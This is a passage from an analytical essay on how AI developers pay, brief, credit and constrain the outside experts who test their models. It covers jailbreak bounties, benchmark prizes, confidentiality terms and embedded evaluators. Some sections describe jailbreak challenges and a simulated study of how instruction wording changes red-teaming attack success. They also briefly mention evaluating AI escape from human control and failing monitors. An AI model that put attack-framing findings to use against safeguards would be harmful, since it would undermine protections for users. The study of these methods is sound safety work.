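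These averages treat a small chance of a large sum as equal to a certain smaller sum, which few people with rent to pay would do. Economists often model caution by valuing wealth according to its logarithm, so that going from $20,000 to $40,000 is worth as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. For an expert with $20,000 in savings, the break-even chance for the $25,000 bounty is then:

ln(26,000 / 20,000) / ln(45,000 / 20,000) ≈ 32%

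For an expert with $1 million, it is barely above 24%. Bounties therefore favour people who can afford to lose the time.

As models become harder to break, the cautious experts leave first. At a 30% chance of success, the $25,000 bounty is worth $7,500 on average, which is enough for the millionaire but not for the expert with $20,000. At 2%, both should turn it down. The people who remain enjoy the challenge, have time to spare, overestimate their chances or know a technique that others don't. Some of them may be excellent, but an unclaimed bounty is no longer good evidence that the safeguard is strong, because the people best able to break it may have taken paid work instead.

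Anthropic's bounties show how much unpaid work people will do. Anthropic reported that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype safeguard. VentureBeat reported that the reward was $15,000 and that nobody fully succeeded. At $150 an hour, the same effort would have cost Anthropic at least $450,000. At that rate, the average participant, who spent about 16 hours, would have needed roughly a 16% chance of winning the reward to justify the time financially. Many presumably took part because they found it interesting.

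Anthropic then held a week-long public challenge in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, an average of $162 per participant, and everyone else earned nothing. The results are not directly comparable with those of the earlier test, which had ten questions instead of eight and used a prototype. Still, a developer would have been too confident if it had taken the earlier test's unclaimed reward as proof of safety. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in a later program.

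Open bounties can also overwhelm the people who judge the reports. A report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $25,000 is worth $25 to its sender, who may need only a few minutes if an AI model writes it. If a specialist who costs $150 an hour needs an hour to assess each report, a thousand such reports would cost the developer $150,000 and yield one valid finding on average, while people with good reports waited in the same queue. OpenAI vets applicants to its biology bounty, which should reduce the number of reports, but vetting may also exclude an unknown person with an unusual method.

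Developers can share the risk of failure with experts by paying for their hours and adding a bounty for success. An expert who works 40 hours at $120 an hour, with a 2% chance of winning a $25,000 bounty, would earn $5,300 on average and at least $4,800. In return, the developer can ask for a record of everything the expert tried. With that record, even a failed attempt provides useful evidence about the safeguard, which an unclaimed bounty rarely does.

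### Prizes for new flaws and hard questions

Entrants in a prize contest risk finding nothing, or finding something that the judges like less than another entry. OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming challenge for its gpt-oss models had a $500,000 prize pool and asked for previously unreported vulnerabilities. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that it was unclear which vulnerabilities were already known or whether anyone had addressed them. Entrants could therefore spend weeks on a real flaw and earn nothing because someone else had already reported it.

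Paying only for new flaws also discards useful evidence, because repeated discoveries help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one tester finds 10 flaws and another finds 8, with 4 flaws found by both. If the testers work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they found 14, so about 6 remain. If the second tester reports only the 4 new flaws, nobody can make this estimate. Some flaws are harder to find than others, which usually makes the estimate too low, but even a rough minimum is useful. A small payment for each repeat would preserve this information.

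Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, offered prizes for questions that models got wrong. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's consortium of contributors (2026) report, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that the best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Human reviewers saw a question only after several leading models had failed it. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to review. The prizes averaged only $38 per reviewed question.

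A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong answers, and the screening test keeps only questions that models fail. If models fail 15% of the 950 sound questions and 95% of the 50 faulty ones, the test keeps about 142 sound and 48 faulty questions. That is 19% of the drafts, about the same share as in the real exam, but the proportion with wrong answers has risen from 5% to 25%.

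Reviewers must then remove the errors, which is hardest for questions that few people can answer. The exam's reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. If a model got a question right through faulty reasoning, the rules also encouraged writers to alter the question, for example by adding answer choices.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked all 2,500 questions with the help of outside experts and AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. The revisions fixed ambiguous wording, missing conditions and faulty formatting as well as wrong answers, and some of the uncertain questions needed rarer expertise to judge. The faults in the original exam had made models look less capable than they were. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on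 the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, had earlier found published evidence against the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It blamed the incentive to stump models. The exam's organisers later estimated expert disagreement at about 18% for questions in biology, chemistry and health. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the prizes, because the requirement that models fail would have favoured questions with wrong official answers even without them. The prizes probably made the problem worse by giving people a reason to keep adjusting a question until the models failed.

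After the exam's release, Scale AI announced a bounty for major errors, payable to the first person to report each one. It would have been better to pay for such checks earlier. For example, the organisers could have withheld each prize until another expert reached the official answer without having seen it. This would have taken more expert time and excluded some sound questions that only their writers could solve, but it would have given writers a reason to make sure their answers were correct as well as to make their questions difficult.

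### When the developer pays its own testers

AI companies often pay the outside testers of their models, and the testers know that the company usually wants to release the model. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results of an assessment. It offers all its outside assessors either money or free or discounted use of its models, though some decline because of their own policies.

This policy removes the most obvious incentive to write a lenient report, since an assessor who reports a serious danger still gets the fee. But it does not guarantee the next contract. Suppose an assessor hopes for five more contracts worth $20,000 each. If a harsh report makes each of them 10 percentage points less likely, it costs the assessor $10,000 on average. It is unclear whether developers punish harsh reports in this way. Assessors also have a reason to resist the pressure, because a reputation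 for lenient reports would make their work worthless to everyone else.

A bounty pays testers for showing that a safeguard fails, so the developer saves money by deciding that it held. Clear conditions for success limit disputes, but the developer still has to judge partial successes. An outside judge could settle disputed claims but would need access to the same confidential and possibly dangerous material.

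Employees may have more at stake than contractors, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which could lose value if a safety finding delays a model. One proposal is to pay the people who judge risk entirely in cash. This seems the better choice, since a company cannot rely on every evaluator to accept a large personal loss. Some object that a warning is more convincing when it costs the person who gives it money, and that colleagues are more likely to trust someone who shares their stake in the company. But the company should act on the evidence for a danger, whether or not the evaluator lost money by reporting it.

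Assessors who refuse payment from a developer avoid one conflict of interest, but they need other income, and whoever provides it may also have an interest in the results. Unpaid work also excludes experts who can't afford to work for free. A developer could instead agree on the fee and the number of assessments several years ahead, so that a harsh report would not endanger the next contract. An independent fund that chose and paid the assessors would make them more independent, but the developer would still control their access to its unreleased models.

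## Do feedback and better-designed tasks keep experts working well?

Even well-paid experts who test an unreleased model may never learn whether anyone read their reports. The developer could tell them whether each report was good, how it compared with other experts' judgements, or what the company changed because of it. These kinds of feedback affect skill and motivation differently, and comparing experts with one another can make the data worse.

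### Three kinds of feedback

Telling experts whether a submission was good mainly improves their skill. When a specialist corrected annotators labelling persuasion techniques in memes, they applied fewer wrong labels but still missed techniques. Corrections may also help motivation, because an expert who is unsure what the client wants has little reason to try hard. But useful feedback requires someone who knows the right answer. If three chemists disagree about how useful a model was, a reviewer who tells one of them she is wrong may only be siding with the other two.

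Corrections can also come at the wrong time. Correcting participants during a human baseline would teach them as they take the test, so their scores would no longer measure what they knew beforehand. Graders can safely get corrections on practice items. During real grading, repeatedly being told "correct, harmless" might make them more likely to call the next reply harmless, since people searching for rare targets missed more of them when they got feedback after every display. A weekly list of the dangerous replies a grader missed might avoid this problem.

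Comparison with colleagues can teach as well as motivate. A biologist who marks far more harshly than everyone else may discover that he misread the rubric. Some people will work harder to catch up with their colleagues, while others will lose heart. The danger for safety data is that experts bring their grades into line without learning anything. Suppose each expert moves a share *w* of the way towards the group's average:

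new estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × group average

Suppose five biologists independently estimate the chance that a model's laboratory protocol would work, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of their average is 20/√5, or about 9 points. If the project shows them the average and they all move halfway towards it, the average stays the same, but the standard deviation falls to 10 and the standard error appears to be 4.5. The average then seems twice as precise, even though the panel has no new information about the protocol.

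When experts make yes-or-no judgements, seeing each other's answers can change the result. If only one of five biologists notices a dangerous step, she may withdraw her correct answer after seeing that the other four chose "harmless". Projects should therefore record each expert's grade and reasons before showing anyone else's, and keep the original grades after any discussion. Discussion is still worthwhile because it brought the meme annotators' labels closer to the specialist's.

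Telling experts what changed because of their work probably motivates them most, since it shows them that the work was useful. It can also improve their skill by teaching them which details a developer needs before it can act. However, experts may stop reporting the kinds of problems that the developer never fixes, some of which could be the most serious.

### Experiments on meaningful work

Researchers have tested whether people work longer when they can see their work being used, though on much simpler tasks. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, paid 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find ten places on a sheet of random letters where two s's stood side by side. Students earned 55 cents for the first sheet and five cents less for each one after that, and they could stop whenever they chose. Some students wrote their names on their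 sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. For others, the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them. For the rest, the experimenter shredded each sheet as soon as it was finished.

Students whose sheets were filed completed 9.0 on average, compared with 6.8 for those whose work was ignored and 6.3 for those whose work was shredded. The gap between the last two groups was small enough to be chance, so ignoring people's work discouraged them about as much as destroying it. Acknowledged sheets also cost less, averaging 33 cents each compared with 38 cents for ignored ones, because students whose work was acknowledged kept going at lower pay.

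In a second experiment, 40 male Harvard students built identical Lego figures, earning $2.00 for the first and 11 cents less for each one after that. Students built 10.6 figures on average when the finished ones stayed on the desk, and 7.2 when the experimenter took each figure apart while they built the next. Students who built their first figure quickly tended to build more in total, but only when the figures stayed on the desk. If specialists behaved the same way, pointless work would fail to retain the most able people, although groups of 20 students are weak evidence for that. Ariely and colleagues also paid other people to predict the result. Most got the direction right but guessed only about half the true difference, so managers may underestimate how much pointless work discourages people.

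Both experiments measured how long people would continue. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) also measured how well people worked. Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to mark 90 cells in each of a series of medical images. Pay started at 10 cents an image and fell to 2 cents. They told one group that they were helping cancer researchers find tumour cells, and thanked them. They told a second group only to mark "objects of interest". A third group got the same instructions as the second, plus a warning that their work would be discarded.

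| | Given a purpose | Given no purpose | Told work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Giving workers a purpose got more of them to start and to keep going, for slightly less money an hour, but it did not reliably make them more accurate. Expecting their labels to be discarded had no clear effect on how much work people did, but the share of cells they marked precisely was about 7 percentage points lower than in the group given no purpose. Chandler and Kapelner point out that people who know nobody will check their work have no reason to be careful, so the drop may have little to do with meaning. The workers who expected their labels to be discarded also did not rate the task as less meaningful than the group given no purpose did.

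These results only partly apply to specialists. The tasks lasted minutes or a few hours and paid little, and Chandler and Kapelner do not expect their findings to extend easily to longer employment. Most virologists who test a model also know why the work matters, so telling them again that it helps prevent pandemics may add little. A contractor working for an unnamed client is more like the group that was given no purpose, and would probably benefit more from an explanation.

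The benefit of acknowledgement seems more likely to apply to specialists, because one who submits reports through an online form and hears nothing back is much like a student whose sheets went on the pile. A short reply from someone who has clearly read the report takes little time and might keep that specialist on the project, though expecting more accurate grades as well would be optimistic. But if experts believe that the release date is fixed and that nobody will act on their findings, they may become careless, as the workers who expected their labels to be discarded did.

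### OpenAI's gpt-oss review

In 2025 OpenAI showed that a developer can tell outside experts what it did with their advice before a release. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the company asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to criticise its tests of how dangerous further training could make the model. The reviewers received a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers.

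According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. Some of the changes were substantial. METR (2025) had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. This test mattered because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. An older version of ProtocolQA overstated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added training data on faulty protocols and a new test whose questions the model could not have seen before.

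In the model card, OpenAI explains why it declined the other three urgent recommendations. One was to stop using ProtocolQA to judge whether the model had reached a dangerous level, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a major gap. A reviewer who disagrees with that answer still knows that somebody considered the point. OpenAI also gave METR reasons for the recommendations it had not adopted, but the public card does not include reasons for the eight less urgent ones that OpenAI didn't act on.

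OpenAI and METR also disagree about how many of METR's 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. OpenAI counted 9, but METR's own table adds up to 8. They differ on at least one item, METR's request for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as highly capable. OpenAI listed this as implemented, but METR considered it only partly addressed because OpenAI had not published the criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. A developer that reports on its own response to recommendations should therefore let reviewers confirm each item, and should list partial changes separately.

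The case shows that such a review is feasible, but nobody measured whether the replies made the reviewers more motivated or more careful. The reviewers were also established evaluators with a professional interest in the methods. A plant pathologist on a 20-hour contract might care less about a list of changes, or might value it more because it would be the only sign that the work had mattered.

### Why experts often hear nothing

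Secrecy makes it hard to tell experts what happened to their findings. A detailed account of how a company fixed a safeguard may help someone get round it. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI warns that exposing a new jailbreak could speed up misuse, so the company must control who learns about it. Contract terms OpenAI has published treat an assessor's own work and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so experts who have not heard back cannot freely compare findings with people outside the project.

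Even the gpt-oss reviewers ran into these limits. METR had to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of the research paper and the published version. METR had included it to help explain how OpenAI had followed up on METR's request for clear criteria. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions, but readers lost some evidence of what the advice had achieved.

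Deadlines limit what experts can usefully recommend. OpenAI accepted only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This probably made the advice easier to act on, but it ruled out anything that needed a new laboratory study. In other projects, the developer may decide what to do about a finding only after the expert's contract has ended and the testing staff have moved on to the next model.

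Developers could still answer each report with one of a few fixed replies, such as "reproduced", "already known", "fixed", "not fixed" or "cannot say", and give more detail after release where that is safe. OpenAI describes turning red-teaming findings into automated tests for later models, so another reply could be "added to a permanent test". At ten minutes each, answering 200 reports would take about 33 hours of staff time. That is a lot of time just before a release, but much of the work could wait until a week or two afterwards.

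### What instructions change

Instructions affect experts before any feedback can. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found that instructions varied in 13 ways, including their length, how narrowly they named a risk, and whether they defined harm. Some were a single sentence, while others ran to more than 500 words. Two teams looking for the same kind of harm in the same model might therefore have had very different instructions.

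The researchers then ran a simulation in which all the red teamers were AI agents. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, including Kim and colleagues' study of prejudice in South Korea. An AI model rewrote each set for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attempts. Technical failures reduced this to 20,812, and another AI model judged whether each remaining attempt had succeeded.

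Short and long instructions led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones. Instructions with examples did better than those without, while instructions that defined harm did worse. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition may prompt a refusal. But the researchers did not vary these three features independently. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so the comparison covers only five cases, however many attacks each produced. If a text worked well for some other reason, its examples would look effective too.

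The evidence is better on how precisely the instructions named a harm, because the researchers varied that deliberately. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy. For psychological harm, the broadest and the most detailed instructions both did better than the middle level. A request that names a notorious poison may trigger a refusal that a vaguer one avoids. The results held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker or as the target.

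None of this shows how a person would respond. An AI agent doesn't get bored or embarrassed, and a human biologist is unlikely to refuse a task because the instructions define harm. Definitions of harm may still be worth including for people, even if they reduce successful attacks, because graders need to agree on what counts. A higher success rate can also come from many copies of one attack. Feffer and colleagues present the simulation as a reason to run studies with people, not as a substitute for them.

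Some research on people supports giving clear instructions. Feffer and colleagues review earlier studies in which the clarity and framing of instructions affected how well crowd workers performed, how long they took and how consistent they were. OpenAI recommends telling red teamers about the model and its safeguards, the priority areas, the testing interface and how to record results, but it reports no comparison with other ways of briefing them. A cautious approach would be to give examples to only half of a team. If that half finds more flaws but all of the same kind, the examples have narrowed the search.

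### Sessions, workshops and choice of problems

The teaching consultants whom Szymanski and colleagues followed tried or suggested several changes to the work, but the researchers tested none of them. The developers thought only a workshop would get busy experts to concentrate on the criteria for the AI judge, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts heard about the project, edited draft criteria, compared the chatbot's answers with the judge's ratings and then tried the chatbot. According to Szymanski and colleagues, the experts began to understand the judge's role properly only when they saw sample scores with explanations. The experts made only minor edits and could not see how an edit changed the scores, although one of them asked to.

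A workshop like this seems useful for agreeing on a rubric, because one expert's question can expose a confusion that others share. It is less suitable for grading, because the most senior or talkative person may settle every doubtful case. A sensible order would be to explain the task to the group, work through a few examples, have the experts grade alone, and then discuss the disagreements.

One expert asked to see the criteria beforehand to have time to connect them with real work. Sending material in advance takes little effort, and TasteVal also paid its experts for preparatory reading. If secrecy prevents a developer from sending out an unreleased model's answers, it could send a public model's answers instead. People taking a test to set a human baseline should get the rules and practice questions beforehand, but not the test itself.

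Some indirect evidence supports short sessions. The gradual rise in the Bing judges' scores would inflate the average score by about 2.2 points over a four-hour session, but only 0.5 over a one-hour session. These estimates assume that a break restores a judge completely, and nobody assigned those judges to take breaks. But very short sessions waste time. If an expert needs ten minutes to get back into a problem, splitting four hours of work into 20-minute sessions raises the lost time from ten minutes to two hours. A red teamer halfway through a long attack should be able to continue past the scheduled end of a session.

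A project could test session length on its own graders. For example, 12 graders could alternate between weeks of one-hour and three-hour sessions, in random order, and each grade 50 items with known answers under each arrangement. If they are right about 90% of the time, the project could estimate the difference in accuracy to within roughly 3.4 percentage points. That would reveal a serious decline but miss a small one. The project should also count how many graders leave or ask for fewer hours, because an arrangement that barely affects accuracy may still drive people away.

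Variety is an obvious remedy for boredom, but it may have made the Bing judges slightly less accurate. A reasonable compromise is to vary the problems within a session while keeping the rubric and interface the same. Red teamers who almost never succeed could spend an occasional hour on a weaker model. Kim and colleagues' participants improved after their first success, so a few successes might restore some confidence. However, attacks that work on a weak model may fail on a strong one.

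Letting experts choose their problems probably does more for their interest, and the consultant who picked unusual scenarios did so for that reason. But free choice can leave gaps in safety data. Suppose ten biologists have 30 hours each to cover 100 topics. If they all prefer the same 20 topics, each of those gets 15 hours and the other 80 get none. If the project assigns 20 of each person's hours, spread evenly across the topics, every topic gets at least two hours and the biologists still have 100 hours in total for topics they choose. In a human baseline, participants should not choose their questions at all, but they can still choose when to take breaks.

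## How much do credit, publication rights and independence matter?

Confidential testing rarely leads to the papers that academic careers depend on, so an expert who enjoys the work and gets useful replies may still have nothing to show for it. The best findings are often the hardest to publish because they can be information hazards. A working method for making a pathogen is one example, and a general way around a safeguard is another until the developer fixes it.

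Younger researchers probably lose the most from confidentiality. A professor with a hundred papers will hardly miss one, but a postdoctoral researcher on a three-year contract may have to apply for the next job before a confidential result can be published. Secrecy can also make it hard for colleagues outside the project to describe the work in a letter of reference. METR (2026), for example, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

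### From authorship to no credit

Authorship matters most to academics, because other researchers can read and cite the work. It also makes them answerable for mistakes. It suits question sets better than confidential probing, since researchers often publish at least some of the questions. Humanity's Last Exam offered co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. But an employer cannot tell from the list of names which co-author wrote one question and which wrote twenty. A record of who wrote and who reviewed each question would be more useful to both co-authors.

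A named acknowledgement, for example in a system card, takes less effort to arrange. In 2023 OpenAI told prospective red teamers that it had published many earlier findings in system cards and blog posts, but publishing a finding doesn't necessarily credit the person who made it. An acknowledgement can still help a career. For example, the University of Rochester publicised Andrew White's work on GPT-4 while most details of such testing were confidential.

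However, a name in a system card can look like an endorsement. The expert may have spent ten hours on an early version, reported serious problems and never seen the released model. Letting critics withdraw their names does not solve this. If four experts on a panel of ten think the safeguards are inadequate and three of them decline to appear, the card will list seven people, only one of them a critic. A fairer card would state how many experts took part, which version they tested and for how long, and that a listed name does not imply approval. Experts should also see the wording before they agree to it.

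A developer could instead write a private reference describing the expert's role, field and hours. This would suit work on dangerous biology, because the letter need not mention any finding. However, an expert who hopes for a favorable letter has a reason to soften the report, so both sides should agree on the letter's wording before testing starts. Some experts will want no public credit, such as the scientist who would discuss a dangerous chatbot conversation only anonymously, for fear of professional reprisal.

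Hardly any evidence shows that credit improves experts' work. Co-authorship did not prevent the errors in Humanity's Last Exam, but nobody knows how well anonymous contributors would have done. Peer reviewers at Callaham's journal got only slightly worse over the years, even though reviewers do not become authors of the papers they review. A developer could offer a named acknowledgement to a random half of its graders and compare the two halves on hidden items with known answers. Until someone runs such a test, credit is easier to defend as fair treatment and a recruitment aid than as a way to get more accurate grading.

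### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from agreements with outside parties who test its models before release. Under these terms, assessors may use the resulting work for research, academic publication or teaching if the use is non-commercial, they reveal no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI reviews and approves the text in writing before publication. OpenAI says it checks for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality.

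"Confidential information" includes unreleased models and all their outputs, the assessor's own work, and the terms of the contract itself. So an assessor who thought the terms unfair could not simply publish them.

A model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the proposed publication date, and this applies to each version and snapshot separately. If a biologist tests an early snapshot in March and OpenAI releases a later one in June, the March results still come from an unreleased model. The biologist could avoid that restriction by repeating the tests on the public version, but the answers may differ because OpenAI has changed the safeguards since March, and those changes might be what the biologist wanted to write about.

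Another excerpt ends confidentiality for each piece of information two years after OpenAI discloses it. This excerpt uses different names for the parties, so it may come from a different agreement. Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets, and a developer might well argue that details of an unreleased model qualify. The same excerpt exempts non-commercial research on the public version of the technology. The earlier excerpt's requirement for written approval has no stated end.

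Individual experts may work under quite different terms. Members of OpenAI's 2023 Red Teaming Network often did confidential testing, but the network did not restrict them from publishing their own research.

An organisation can also bear secrecy more easily than a person. If METR has to keep one report private, it can publish others and keep its reputation. A chemist who does one testing project a year has no others to show if that one stays private. Even when an evaluation organisation wins the right to publish, it decides whose names go on the report, so the biologist who did the work may not benefit.

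### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluation organisations obtained much better access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that outsiders should examine its private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions, because it cannot itself publish safety-relevant information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

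Сизов (2026) describes the terms in the most detail in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

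In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details from Apollo.

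| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams use | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company may ask to remove | Information in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
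| What evaluators may say about removals | Whether they consider them justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Transluce also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its staff can test at least one of them. If the worst behaviour appears only in those models, the public report will omit it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management will read them. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

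Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from conversations. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system often fails, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but Apollo may never be able to publish a remark it can't verify independently.

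Critics complained that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September and delivered much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values talking to employees because they point out what outsiders have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

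The dispute had escalated by 5 December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under the 2025 contract terms, an assessor would have needed written permission to discuss those conditions and limits.

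Specialists whom developers hire directly have none of these rights. A plant pathologist who spends 20 hours testing a model has no office in the developer's building, no board committee to appeal to and usually no report of her own.

### Does company review soften criticism?

There is a strong case for letting a company review a report before publication when the report could teach someone to make a weapon or defeat a safeguard. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable, since publishing an attack is more dangerous while it still works. Company staff can also catch mistakes, because they know how their systems work and an outsider with six weeks' access will misread some of what they see.

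Commercial secrecy is harder to weigh. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a much wider right than the one it had described in October, which covered only preset categories. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

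A UK parliamentary committee then asked about the missing material. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions, so it was not hiding a finding that it disputed. But METR noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other specialists could not offer their own without seeing it.

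*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that private verification is a poor basis for safety standards. Accountants can verify a company's figures privately because they have settled methods, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgement that other people need to examine.

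According to evaluators, many removals make little difference. OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5 assessment led METR to cut some details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the cuts did not affect the conclusions or the tone. Readers have to take that on trust, since those who judged the effect of the cuts had also agreed to them.

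Evaluators may also soften a report themselves, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges with unusual frankness. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and could not block the final report, but METR still depends on good relations with such companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, set a fairly high bar for objecting to removals, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Dropping weak claims is good practice, but evaluators may demand stronger evidence for claims that would annoy a company than for claims that would please it.

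Companies could also leave that exercise silently at any point before approving the use of their information. Suppose that 20 of every 100 companies have a serious problem, and that half of those 20 withdraw when they see what the evaluator has found. Of the 90 that remain, 10 have a serious problem, so readers would see a rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%. The overall picture would be too favourable even if every published report were accurate. METR names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether any others started and withdrew. Publishing the number of companies that started, even without their names, would be a simple correction.

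METR stands by its conclusions and regards the exercise as a big improvement on arrangements that gave companies the right to approve its reports. That seems right, because a company that can block publication threatens independence more than one that can only remove details, provided the evaluator can say that details were removed and how much they mattered.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

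Experts can also object to secrecy about whom they are working for. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. To prevent leaks, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and followed strict rules, such as not discussing the problems by email. Many did not know that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

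Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support publicly on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and an impressive score on the benchmark. An Epoch contractor then complained in the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that contributors should have known this when they decided whether to take part. The post suggested that even some of the FrontierMath paper's named authors had not known. If so, they had received authorship, the most valuable form of credit, without knowing who sponsored the project.

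Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised, as Fortune (2025) reported. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and who could see the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* differs slightly, saying that Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but not from saying that an AI company was involved. The contract would then only partly explain why Epoch did not tell all the contributors. Epoch had told some mathematicians about the company funding, but not systematically.

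OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. When a commenter urged Epoch to get that in writing, one contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept it.

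A company that promises not to train on the problems can still use them to build a stronger model. It can run dozens of small experimental models on a good test and keep whichever design scores best. Some commenters thought this betrayed contributors who had hoped to warn of dangerous abilities. Others thought the benefit of better public information about AI outweighed this drawback.

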